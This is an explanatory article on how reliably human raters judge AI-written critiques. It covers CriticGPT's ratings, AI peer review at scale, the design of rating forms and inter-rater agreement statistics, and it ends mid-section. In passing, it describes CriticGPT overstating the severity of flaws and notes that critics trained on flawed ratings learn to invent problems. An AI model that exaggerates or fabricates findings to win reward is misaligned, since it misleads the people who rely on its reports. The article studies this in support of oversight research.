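# The Reliability of Human Raters Who Judge AI-Written Critiques

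## What raters judge and what their ratings are used for

Critique rating is the practice of asking people to judge criticisms of a piece of work, such as a computer program, an answer to a question or a scientific paper. A critique is a text that points out flaws in the work. Its writer, called the critic, is sometimes a person and increasingly a large language model, the kind of AI system that underlies ChatGPT. The rater reads the work and the critique together and decides whether the criticisms are right, whether they matter, and whether the critic has missed anything serious. AI developers use these ratings to train critics, and researchers use them to find out which critics are good, so both groups have to assume that the raters are mostly right.

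The work, the critique of the work, and the rating of the critique are separate. Bad work can get a bad critique if the critic complains about the wrong things. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the following notation. A model receives a question Q and produces an answer A. A critic receives Q and A and produces a critique C. A rater receives Q, A and C and answers yes or no to whether C points out a legitimate shortcoming of A. In one of the paper's examples, the question asked for the setting of a short story about a quiet king, and the answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critic wrote that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the king is "Minecraft Steve"), and the rater answered yes.

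Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. A model would point out flaws and a person would confirm them. They acknowledged that this assumes judging a critique is easier than judging the original work, much as verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. People given the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4. Contractors supplied the ratings used to train it. They had general programming skill but did not always know the particular software library involved.

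Both models are long obsolete, but AI critiques have since become common. By March 2026 Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, had written 60 million code reviews and accounted for more than one in five reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found more than 4.1 million merged pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that 25 AI tools had reviewed. Among 518,000 of these, more than half showed no human activity after the AI's review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found at least 248,641 pull requests that AI had both written and reviewed, up from almost none in early 2025.

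Scientific peer review now uses AI-written critiques too. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that their system wrote all of these reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar a paper. The AI reviews gave no scores, and each paper also received at least two human reviews. The organisers afterwards surveyed authors and committee members about the quality of both kinds. Elsewhere, some reviewers use AI without labelling it. Dudík found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers whom the organisers of the machine learning conference ICML 2026 had forbidden to use language models reported using one anyway.

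### A function that guards a directory

In one example from McAleese and colleagues, short enough to check by hand, the task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses access to anything outside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution converts the path to its absolute form, then uses Python's `startswith()` to test whether it starts with the text "/safedir". If the test fails, the function raises an error. Otherwise it opens the file for reading.

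CriticGPT attached three comments to this code and a closing line saying that all the issues need fixing. Each comment is a critique item, meaning one criticism of one aspect of the work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the same unit in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where they asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

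The first item is that the `startswith()` test is insecure because of similarly named directories and symbolic links. The item is right, and the flaw is serious. The path "/safedir_other/x" passes the test because it begins with "/safedir", so the function opens a file in a different directory, which the task ruled out. The code compares text when it should compare directories. Symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another place, also get past the test. A link inside "/safedir" can lead to the system's password file and still have an acceptable path.

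Even for this item, a rater has to decide whether an incomplete remedy counts against a correct diagnosis. CriticGPT recommended Python's `commonpath()` function "or a more robust method". `commonpath()` handles "/safedir_other/x" correctly, since the longest path that file shares with "/safedir" is "/". But it compares only the text of the paths, so the vulnerability involving symbolic links remains unless the programmer resolves the links first.

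The second item is that opening the file only for reading ignores users who might want to write to it, and that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. Nobody asked to be able to write to the file, so the first complaint only describes a feature that someone might want one day. The code does specify a mode, and read-only is the cautious choice.

The third item concerns error handling: the function prints error messages, which may leak sensitive details, and it treats every kind of error alike, which supposedly risks "undefined behavior". This criticism is partly right, because after an error the function prints a message and returns nothing, so the program that called it may fail later in a confusing way. But that behaviour is well defined, and it doesn't let anyone reach a forbidden file. McAleese and colleagues concede in their caption that CriticGPT found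 a real vulnerability but overstated the severity of the rest. The critique's closing line adds to the overstatement by treating all three items as equally serious.

### How a rater can get it wrong

Suppose a rater knows Python reasonably well and has ten minutes. The rater tests the first item with an obviously forbidden path, "/etc/passwd", and the function blocks it. The rater concludes that the guard works and marks the criticism as incorrect, which is a wrongful rejection because the criticism is true.

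Suppose CriticGPT had added a fourth item claiming that an attacker could escape using the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd", where ".." means "go up one directory". The attack would fail because the function converts the path to its absolute form, "/etc/passwd", before testing it. The item would be an invented flaw, a problem that a critique asserts but that does not exist. The attack is well known and would succeed against a function that tested the path as typed, so a rater who recognises it and doesn't trace the code will mark the item as correct. This mistake is called a wrongful acceptance.

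The remaining error can arise if we delete the first item from the original critique. That leaves two plausible remarks, about file modes and error messages, and nothing about the guard, which is a grave omission. Yet a rater who checks the critique item by item finds nothing alarming and may well report that the critic covered everything important.

Even a careful rater can struggle to notice an omission, because nothing in the critique marks it. Wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection both concern a claim on the page, so the rater at least knows where to look. To be sure that a critique missed nothing serious, the rater has to review the function from scratch, and the assumption that checking is easier than finding no longer helps. McAleese and colleagues worried about this, and also about contractors' ability to validate obscure claims, so they paid contractors to insert bugs into the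 code and describe them. A rater then has a description of at least one known flaw, called a reference flaw, and can look for it in the critique.

Raters also make milder mistakes, such as treating a nitpick (a true but trivial criticism) as a serious flaw. How often this happens depends a good deal on the questions on the rating form.

### Agreement and truth

Reliability is how closely ratings agree when another rater, or the same rater later, judges the same critique. Validity is how closely ratings match the facts about the work. Reliability is easier to measure, by paying for a second rating and comparing it with the first. Measuring validity requires an independent way to find out what is true, such as running the function on "/safedir_other/x".

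High reliability does not guarantee validity. If five raters all test the `startswith()` criticism with "/etc/passwd", they will all wrongly reject it, and their agreement will be perfect. This can happen under ordinary conditions, since raters with similar training, the same instructions and the same time limit may well take the same shortcut.

Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum on their average error rate. If a yes-or-no question has a true answer and two raters answer differently, one of them is wrong. So if a pair disagrees on 30% of items, their error rates must average at least 15%. Agreement sets no maximum, since two raters who never disagree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

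Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty with automatic judges. They counted an AI tool's comment as useful if the developer later acted on it, and used a language model to match comments to actions. Models from three different families agreed closely on the matches, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The ranking of tools also held steady when they split the data by date. They were clear that these results didn't establish that the scores measure quality. If developers tend to act on easy suggestions instead of useful ones, tools that make easy suggestions will consistently score higher.

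As an outside check, experts assessed 150 comments without seeing the model's verdict or the developer's response, and judged that 60.7% raised real issues. Across 11 tools, the experts' assessments of accuracy correlated with the automatic scores at 0.69. This is decent support for the automatic scores if the experts were right, though 11 tools is a small sample.

Researchers can also check whether a comment is true separately from whether it was accepted. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that guide AI agents, checked the claim in each comment against the code and documentation. Of 1,987 substantive comments, the researchers removed 25 (1.26%) as false. Acceptance counts alone would not have shown how many comments were false.

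### Where the ratings go

The first use of ratings is to train critics. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate several critiques of each answer. They then trained a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which critique a rater would rank higher, and adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was also used to train ChatGPT.

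Rating errors therefore affect what the critic learns to aim for. If raters often accept invented flaws, the critic learns to invent them. If they reject criticisms that take effort to confirm, it learns to avoid subtle findings like the one about "/safedir_other/x". And if they fail to notice omissions, two safe remarks about error messages can be rated as highly as that finding. Random errors bias the critic less, but they make the ratings less informative. McAleese and colleagues found that critics did far worse when the training data included only code without inserted bugs, and suspected that lower agreement among the raters had produced a poorer reward model. This is plausible but hardly settled. Many unmodified answers contain no severe flaw, as they note, so those critics may simply have had less to learn from.

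Ratings also serve to compare critics. Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, and McAleese and colleagues turned the preferences into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The probability that a rater prefers critic A to critic B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. On bugs that had arisen naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points.

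Random errors shrink such leads but leave the better critic ahead. If perfect raters would prefer critic A 80% of the time, its lead would be about 241 points. If one judgment in five flips by chance, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the lead drops to 131. Errors that favour one side are more dangerous, because they can change the order. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. That lead would disappear if the scientists had wrongly passed about 12 in every 100 of the AI's criticisms and none of the human's. That would be a large error in one direction, but an auditor should still try to rule it out.

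King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, concluded that AI reviews of journal articles now beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct. Part of their evidence came from former editors, who chose the reviews they preferred. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objected that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a peer reviewer would, and so could not judge the scientific depth of a review. This objection concerns validity, so it would apply even if the editors had all agreed with one another.

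Comparisons of this kind also happen inside products. GitHub tracks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Copilot's comments from developers, who act as raters without having been recruited or instructed. It kept a slower model partly because that model raised the rate of positive reactions by 6%.

The third use is to check automatic graders. Human rating is slow and expensive (Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours), so researchers often have a language model grade the critiques, then ask people to verify a sample of its grades. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had three expert developers label 60 review comments. The automatic grader matched the majority label on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues had experts repeat 125 of their grader's matching decisions, and the experts agreed with the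 grader on 85.6%.

Here the human answer is treated as correct (the "ground truth"), so when a rater is wrong, a grader loses a mark for the right answer and gains one for making the same mistake. If a grader agrees with the raters on 85.6% of yes-or-no decisions and the raters are wrong on 10% of them, the grader's real accuracy could lie anywhere from 75.6% to 95.6%. Those 125 decisions also help to support the grader's scores on some 500,000 pull requests.

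## Choosing what to ask about each critique

Suppose two critics review the same faulty program. One describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim. The other misses the bug and raises two quibbles. A rater who must give each critique a single score has to weigh the false claim against the missed bug, and two raters can do this differently even if they agree on every fact. McAleese and colleagues use this case to explain why their form asked contractors several questions about each critique.

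The right balance also depends on what the critic is for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and value each of its findings as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where C_saved is the cost that a true finding avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is the damage a false one does. Say that a comment has a 60% chance of being right, takes 5 minutes to check, and wastes 20 more if it is wrong. If the bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worth 36 − 5 − 8 = 23 minutes. If the bug would have cost ten minutes, the comment loses 7. Trębacz and colleagues point out that even a true comment about style can have negative value. They also accept more false alarms from automatic checks during training than from a reviewer whose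 comments people have to read. A form that records truth and importance separately lets a researcher apply either set of costs afterwards, whereas an overall score already contains the rater's own.

Separate questions also show which judgments are unreliable. *TADDLE* (2026), a study of deficient AI-written peer reviews, had two people label the defects in each of 90 reviews. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether a review was unprofessional, 0.70 on whether it lacked evidence, and 0.38 on whether it contained wrong information. Raters can recognise rudeness from the review alone, but they have to know the paper to spot wrong information. A single label hides such differences. Pereira and colleagues had experts label each code review comment as Bug Hit, Valid Suggestion or Noise. If two experts split between Valid Suggestion and Noise, their labels don't show whether they disagreed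 about the facts or about whether the comment was worth making.

### Whole critiques or single items

The answer to a question about a whole critique is often hard to interpret. McAleese and colleagues asked raters whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. If each problem listed has a 10% chance of being fake, a critique that lists two has a 19% chance of containing a fake one, and a critique that lists ten has a 65% chance, even though the critics that wrote them are equally accurate. Rating each problem separately avoids this effect of length.

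Someone then has to split the critiques into items, and how they do it affects the results. For example, CriticGPT's comment on error handling in the "/safedir" function is partly wrong when judged as one item. When judged as three (leaked details, errors treated alike, undefined behaviour), it is two fair remarks and one false one. Kim and colleagues split human reviews by hand, following the bullet points and words like "First" and "Second" that reviewers use to separate their points. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to train reward models, has a language model split them. The model must keep every claim, even vague or unsupported ones, must not correct mistakes or add evidence, and must copy out the words each claim comes from. Human splitters could use the same rules, since correcting a false claim while splitting makes the critic look better than it is.

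Some items are questions, and it is hard to see how a rater could mark a question as correct or incorrect. One of Kim and colleagues' sample items, for example, asks whether the authors would recommend any of three quantum chemistry methods. *ReviewScore* (2025) sorted 657 points from peer reviews into 422 arguments, 143 questions and 92 claims before people judged them. A rater can check whether the paper already answers a question.

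Ratings of individual items don't capture what a review omits, so Kim and colleagues also asked each scientist to compare whole reviews. GPT-5.2 had a larger share of good items than the best-rated human reviewer, but the scientists judged its whole review to match or exceed the best human one in only 48.6% of cases. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers could write at most five items, while human reviews averaged 8.8.

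### Scores or comparisons

Raters use scales differently from one another, and one rater's scoring may change over a week. McAleese and colleagues used side-by-side comparisons to reduce this problem, reasoning that human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on each question, and the researchers counted which critique scored higher. This discards the size of the difference, so a score of 2 against 1 counts the same as 7 against 1.

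A purely relative score doesn't show whether any of the critiques is good. In *AesCanvas* (2026), a collection of critiques of images, two raters judged five critiques of each image on four yes-or-no criteria. A critique earned a point if it was strong compared with the other four, so five poor critiques could earn the same points as five excellent ones.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) combines scoring with comparison. Its raters scored critiques one at a time, but by default they saw critiques of the same position in sequence, without being told the source. This made the critiques easier to compare while still giving each a standalone score. Rankings alone would not have been enough, because many positions had only one critique, or only bad ones, and ranking bad critiques against each other is of little use.

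### The CriticGPT form

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form with six questions. All but the last used a scale from 1 to 7 on which 4 meant "I'm unsure".

| Question | 1 means | 7 means | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the reference flaw? | Definitely missed | Definitely included | What the description of the flaw means, and whether the critique makes the same point |
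| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | It missed some | It mentioned all of them | Every serious flaw in the code |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Yes | Which true criticisms are trivial for this task |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Yes | Whether each claim is true |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise | How much explanation the points need |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best | All of the above for four critiques, and how to weigh the answers |

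The second question is much the hardest because it asks about omissions, although it looks like the others. The third is partly a matter of taste and also depends on who will use the program. A missing error message could matter in a bank's software but may not in a private script.

For the first four questions, the scale measures how sure the rater is, not how good the critique is. A critique with one obviously fake problem gets a 7, and so does a critique with five. The scale also changes direction between questions. On the second question "yes, it missed something" is a 1, while on the third and fourth "yes" is a 7, so a hurried contractor could easily enter the opposite of what they meant. McAleese and colleagues did ask for a written rationale, which would help expose such slips, and a more experienced person checked a random sample of tasks (a median of 14% for each contractor).

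On code with inserted bugs, contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the reference flaw than about omissions, nitpicks or fake problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings and came without a reference flaw. They agreed considerably more on code with inserted bugs and a description of each bug.

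McAleese and colleagues suggest that the description gave contractors something concrete to judge by. I think that's likely, but their comparison also changed the code. Inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones, so a critique that caught one may have been more obviously better. A cleaner test would show the same critiques to two groups of raters and give only one group the description. The researchers also broke ties at random, which pulls the agreement rate towards 50%. If a third of pairs involve a tie and raters agree on 80% of the rest, the reported rate would be about 70%.

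The overall rating matters most for training because the reward model learned to predict it. The researchers suspected that low agreement between raters had spoiled the reward model for critics trained without inserted bugs. That suspicion therefore concerns the overall rating, which combines everything into one question. The evidence for it is indirect, since the researchers judged those critics with GPT-4 instead of human raters.

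### What a reference flaw does

Given a reference flaw, a rater only has to check whether a critique matches it, rather than search for flaws unaided. For the "/safedir" function, the description might read, "The function compares text, so it also accepts '/safedir_other/x'." A rater who would never have thought of that path can still see that CriticGPT's comment about similarly named directories matches this description.

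The rater still needs a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose a critique's only point is that symbolic links get past the `startswith()` test. It would concern the right line but a different weakness, and two careful raters could disagree about whether it had caught the flaw. Kim and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured how much reviewers' comments overlap. They separated the target of a criticism (the part of the paper it concerns) from the criticism itself and from the evidence. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, the target is the same but the criticisms differ. Kim and colleagues counted two items as similar if the target and the criticism were the same, whatever the evidence. Under that rule, the comment about symbolic links would not be a match.

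A reference flaw doesn't help a rater judge the critique's other claims. The description above doesn't show whether CriticGPT was right about file modes or error messages. A reference flaw also doesn't help when the critic finds a real flaw that nobody had recorded, and a rater may be tempted to treat that flaw as fake because it isn't in the description. Trębacz and colleagues had this problem when they tested their reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. Given more computing time, the reviewer may report new problems, which the test can't verify without more human work.

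The person who wrote the bug description shouldn't rate the critiques. To make CriticGPT's training data, each contractor inserted bugs, described them, and then compared three AI critiques with a "gold" critique made from those descriptions. These contractors usually rated their own critique higher than independent raters did. For the final evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

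Giving raters a whole reference critique seems to help less than giving them a single reference flaw. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), raters saw an expert's critique of an artwork beside the AI's and scored the AI's on five scales, including depth and factual accuracy. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.43. This is weak evidence because art is a different subject from code, but asking whether a critique is as deep as the expert's leaves far more to the rater's judgment than asking whether it mentions a bug already described to them.

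### Correct, then significant, then well supported

Kim and colleagues gave their scientists no reference flaws. For each item, the scientists first answered the question "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?" Those who chose "Correct" then rated the item as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

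This cascade saves work and avoids silly questions, such as how important a non-existent flaw is. But an error at the first step removes the item from the later steps. Of the 908 items that two scientists rated, only 743 were left for comparing judgments of significance and 583 for comparing judgments of evidence.

The cascade also changes what the later results mean. Of the study's 442 ratings of GPT-5.2's items, 384 were "Correct", and 260 of those were also "Significant". That is 68% of the correct ones but 59% of all of them. For the best-rated human reviewers, the figures are 53% and 50%. GPT-5.2's lead on significance is therefore 14 points among correct items but 9 among all items. An author who has to read the whole review should care more about the second figure.

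The first question matters most. The guidelines required scientists to choose "Not Correct" if there was "any slight doubt", meaning that at least one aspect of the main point was incorrect or unclear. The option on the answer sheet mentioned only an incorrect component. A scientist who is 90% sure that a criticism is true could follow the guidelines and mark it "Not Correct", or follow the sheet and mark it "Correct". Kim and colleagues held no training session that might have revealed such differences.

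A rough calculation shows how much the strict rule could matter. GPT-5.2 received 58 "Not Correct" ratings out of 442, making it 86.9% correct. The best-rated human reviewers received 73 out of 1,139, making them 93.6% correct. If half of the "Not Correct" ratings in each group reflected only slight doubt or unclear writing, and a more lenient form had turned them into "Correct", the figures would rise to 93.4% and 96.8%, and the gap would shrink from 6.7 points to 3.4. The real proportion is unknown and might differ between the groups. The strict rule does make raters less likely to accept incorrect critiques, but it also makes them more likely to reject correct ones.

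For the same reason, counting "Not Correct" ratings is a poor way to measure how many flaws the AI invented. The rating covers false claims, true claims that were badly expressed, and claims the scientist couldn't settle.

The form also had no way to record that a criticism was true but exaggerated. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the CERN laboratory keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Of the 260 comments in which scientists described a weakness of the AI reviewers, 54 concerned this kind of ignorance of a field's norms, and another 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or out of scope. The significance question catches some of these cases, but it measures how much a point matters, not whether the critic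 overstated it.

### Recording the rater's own view first

A confident critique can change how the rater sees the work. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) tried to prevent this by having crowdworkers judge a language model's explanation before they saw the critique of it. Each worker read a multiple-choice question in science or common sense, along with the model's answer and explanation. The worker chose the explanation's flaws from a list of eight types, such as incorrect information or a conclusion that didn't match the answer, and scored the explanation from 0 to 5. The worker then read the critique and scored it from 0 to 3. This scale had no middle option, so the worker had to decide whether the critique was acceptable.

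The first answers are useful even if they don't protect the worker's judgment, because the researcher can compare them with the critique. In 81% of cases, GPT-4's critique named a type of flaw that the workers had also chosen. The other cases are worth checking, since either the critic or the workers may have missed something.

Gu and colleagues didn't compare this order with the usual one, so its effect on the ratings is unknown. Crowdworkers rated 92% of critiques as good and experts 86%. The researchers called these figures comparable, but the difference could also mean that the crowdworkers were slightly too generous. It's hard to tell because the two groups appear to have rated different critiques. The method could also lead raters to become attached to their own list and reject anything that isn't on it.

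Asking raters to write their own critiques also takes a lot of time for harder work. A grade-school science question takes little time to think through, but McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed a median of about 50 minutes to critique a piece of code. For code or papers, it may be more practical to ask for a short list of the worst flaws, or to have only some of the raters write critiques.

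### A compact form

The form below combines the more useful parts of these designs. It should be piloted first, because combining the parts may create new problems. Gu and colleagues piloted their form with 100 questions.

Before the critique appears:

1. *What are the most serious flaws you can find in this work?* This records what the rater thought before the critic could influence them.

For each item:

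2. *Is the criticism true?* (true, partly true, false, cannot tell) "Partly true" is for a sound point with a false detail, and "cannot tell" keeps doubt separate from falsehood. If the item is a question, the rater instead says whether the work already answers it.
3. *What did you check?* One line is enough. It lets a second person see whether the rater ran the code, read the relevant passage or relied on memory.
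4. *If the criticism is true or partly true, how much does it matter?* (serious, worth fixing, trivial) This identifies nitpicks without counting them as errors.
5. *Does the critic make it sound more serious than it is?* (yes, no) This catches true criticisms that exaggerate.

For the whole critique, after the earlier answers are locked:

6. *Here is a known flaw. Does the critique describe the same problem in the same place?* (yes, partly, no) Raters agree best on this kind of question. The description comes late because it would give away part of the answer to the first question.
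7. *Did the critique miss any other serious flaw? If so, name it.* A named flaw can be checked by someone else, which a score for completeness cannot. A "no" means only that the rater didn't find one.
8. *Which of these critiques would you rather have received?* This is worth asking only if the study needs a ranking. It comes last so that the rater has already looked at the facts, and researchers should report it separately from the other answers.

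## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest way to measure agreement between two raters is to count how often they give the same answer on the same critiques. This count is a poor measure when most of the criticisms are true, because two raters can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about which ones are false. Statisticians have several corrections for this problem, but their results can range from high to low agreement on the same ratings.

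This happened to Kim and colleagues, who publish enough counts for a reader to recompute their results and see where the gap comes from.

### The scientists and the items

Of their 82 papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in the health sciences. Most of the papers (73) came from *Nature Communications*. For every paper, the journal had released the peer reviews and the pre-review manuscript was also available, so the AI reviewers could work from the version the human reviewers had read. The scientists rated the criticisms of up to three human reviewers and three AI reviewers per paper. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and could open the paper's supplementary files and code.

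Kim and colleagues recruited the 45 scientists by email from 25 institutions. About half were faculty members and nine were PhD students. Each received a list of ten papers and picked the ones they felt qualified to judge. One scientist rated every item for 55 of the papers. Two scientists independently rated every item for the other 27, which gave 908 items with two ratings. All the agreement figures come from those 27 papers.

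### Four measures from one table

Both scientists chose "Correct" for 743 of the 908 items, and both chose "Not Correct" for 36. They disagreed about the remaining 129. The published counts don't show how many of these each scientist marked "Not Correct", so the table below is a reconstruction that splits the 129 evenly.

| | Second scientist: "Correct" | Second scientist: "Not Correct" | Total |
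|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist: "Correct" | 743 | 65 | 808 |
| First scientist: "Not Correct" | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Total | 807 | 101 | 908 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which the answers match, here (743 + 36) / 908 = 85.8%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. If two people each mark about 89% of items "Correct" without reading them, they'll often give the same answer. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this with the formula

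kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the percent agreement, written as a fraction, and p_e is the agreement expected from luck. To estimate the luck, Cohen used each rater's own habits:

p_e = p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2),

where p_1 and p_2 are the shares of items that the two raters mark "Correct". Both are about 0.889 here, so p_e is 0.803 and kappa is (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28.

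*Gwet's AC1*, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same overall formula but a different estimate of luck:

p_e = 2 × π × (1 − π),

where π is the average of p_1 and p_2. This gives 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197, so AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82.

*Agreement on one category* leaves out the items that neither rater put in that category. For "Not Correct" it is

2 × both / (2 × both + disputed) = 2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 129) = 36%.

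If we pick a "Not Correct" rating at random, there is a 36% chance that the other scientist also rated the item "Not Correct". For a "Correct" rating, the chance that the other scientist agreed is 92%.

The reconstruction reproduces both coefficients Kim and colleagues report, 0.28 and 0.82. That doesn't prove the split was even, since a split of 90 to 39 would also give a kappa of 0.28. But the 36% would be the same however the disputed items were split.

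### The case for AC1, and its limits

On a widely used verbal scale for these coefficients, a kappa of 0.28 counts as "fair" and an AC1 of 0.82 as "almost perfect". Kim and colleagues made AC1 their main measure because kappa can be low when one answer dominates, even if the raters nearly always match, a problem known as the kappa paradox. This also happened with the question about evidence, where scientists matched on 88.0% of items and AC1 was 0.86, but kappa was only 0.12.

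Kappa depends on the mix of true and false criticisms as well as on the raters' accuracy. Suppose two raters judge independently and each is right 95% of the time, on true and false criticisms alike. They will agree on 90.5% of items whatever the mix. If half the criticisms are false, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are false, it falls to 0.45, though the raters are just as accurate, while AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. So a low kappa isn't by itself evidence of careless raters, and comparing kappas from two studies can mislead if one had a much larger share of false criticisms.

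AC1 has the opposite weakness. As one answer becomes rarer, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement shrinks towards zero, so AC1 counts nearly all agreement on the common answer as real. A rater who marked every item "Correct" without reading it would agree with a scientist who rejects the average share of items 89% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.88. Both figures are higher than the second scientist's. Kappa and agreement on "Not Correct" would both be 0.

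Raw agreement can mislead researchers who use it to approve an automatic grader. Kim and colleagues had three AI models rate the same 908 items. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to the first scientist on correctness, matching on 87.9% of items, slightly more than the second scientist did. But a rater who called every criticism correct would probably have matched on slightly more still. To show that the model can recognise a false criticism, researchers would need to measure its agreement with the scientists on "Not Correct" ratings.

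When two raters reject the same share of items, kappa equals their agreement on "Not Correct" after correction for chance. A scientist who rejected items at random at that same rate would confirm 11% of the other's rejections. The actual scientists confirmed 36%, so kappa is (0.36 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.28. Despite the "paradox," the low kappa matters for judging whether scientists can tell which criticisms are false, though the 85.8% agreement is enough to judge whether a typical rating would survive a second opinion.

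### Counting false criticisms

The 36% is an average over AI-written and human-written items, and the figure differs a good deal between the two. Kim and colleagues give the percent agreement for each type, along with the number of items whose significance was compared. Both scientists must have called those items correct. The other counts in the table below are derived from these figures, so its last two columns are also a reconstruction.

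| | All items | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rated twice | 908 | 340 | 568 |
| Both "Correct" | 743 | 273 | 470 |
| Both "Not Correct" | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| Disputed | 129 | 42 | 87 |
| Percent agreement | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Agreement on "Correct" | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement on "Not Correct" | 36% | 54% | 20% |

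AC1 and percent agreement barely change between the columns. But when one scientist rejected an AI's criticism, the other also rejected it about half the time, compared with one time in five for human criticisms.

One possible reason is that some AI mistakes are easy to settle by checking the paper. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on future air quality in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. Both scientists rejected this, and one pointed to the lines of the manuscript that describe the correction. Kim and colleagues collected 37 comments about AI reviewers calling something missing when the paper contained it. The AI reviewers also had to state a main point and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers wrote freely, so it may have been less clear what a human criticism was claiming. Raters judged truth and clarity together, so some of the 87 disputes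 may have been about clarity.

Now suppose a researcher wants to report how often each kind of reviewer makes a false criticism. The answer depends heavily on what the researcher does with disputed items:

| Rule for calling an item false | AI-written | Human-written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scientists reject it | 7.4% | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| Average of the two scientists' rates | 13.5% | 9.6% | 1.4 |
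| At least one scientist rejects it | 19.7% | 17.3% | 1.1 |

Depending on the rule for counting doubly rated items, these ratings can support the claim that AI reviewers make false criticisms nearly four times as often as human reviewers, or almost equally often. The AI reviewers do worse under every rule, so the direction of the difference seems fairly safe, but its size is uncertain. Kim and colleagues in effect use the middle rule, because they count each rating of a doubly rated item as a separate observation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the raters' errors.

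Those errors are large compared with the number of false criticisms the researcher is trying to count. Each disputed item contains one wrong rating, so at least 129 of the 1,816 ratings, or 7.1%, were wrong, while raters chose "Not Correct" in only 11.1% of all ratings. Errors of this size can also inflate the count. The imaginary raters who are right 95% of the time would reject 9.5% of criticisms when only 5% were false, because they would mistakenly reject some of the many true ones. The same errors would have a much smaller relative effect on a count of true criticisms, which would come out at 90.5% instead of 95%.

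The figures for joint rejections are also less certain than a total of 908 items suggests. Only 11 human-written items were rejected by both scientists. If both had also rejected five of the items they disagreed on, agreement on "Not Correct" would have been 28% instead of 20%. The items are not independent either, since they come from 27 papers, and one severe scientist or confusing manuscript can affect dozens of them at once. Kim and colleagues accounted for this in their main results by repeatedly resampling whole papers to calculate confidence intervals. They report the agreement coefficients without intervals, but the same method would work there.

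For a yes-or-no question, a study should publish all four cells of the table. They take up less space than a defence of one coefficient, and readers can use them to calculate whichever measure suits their purpose.

### Scales with an order

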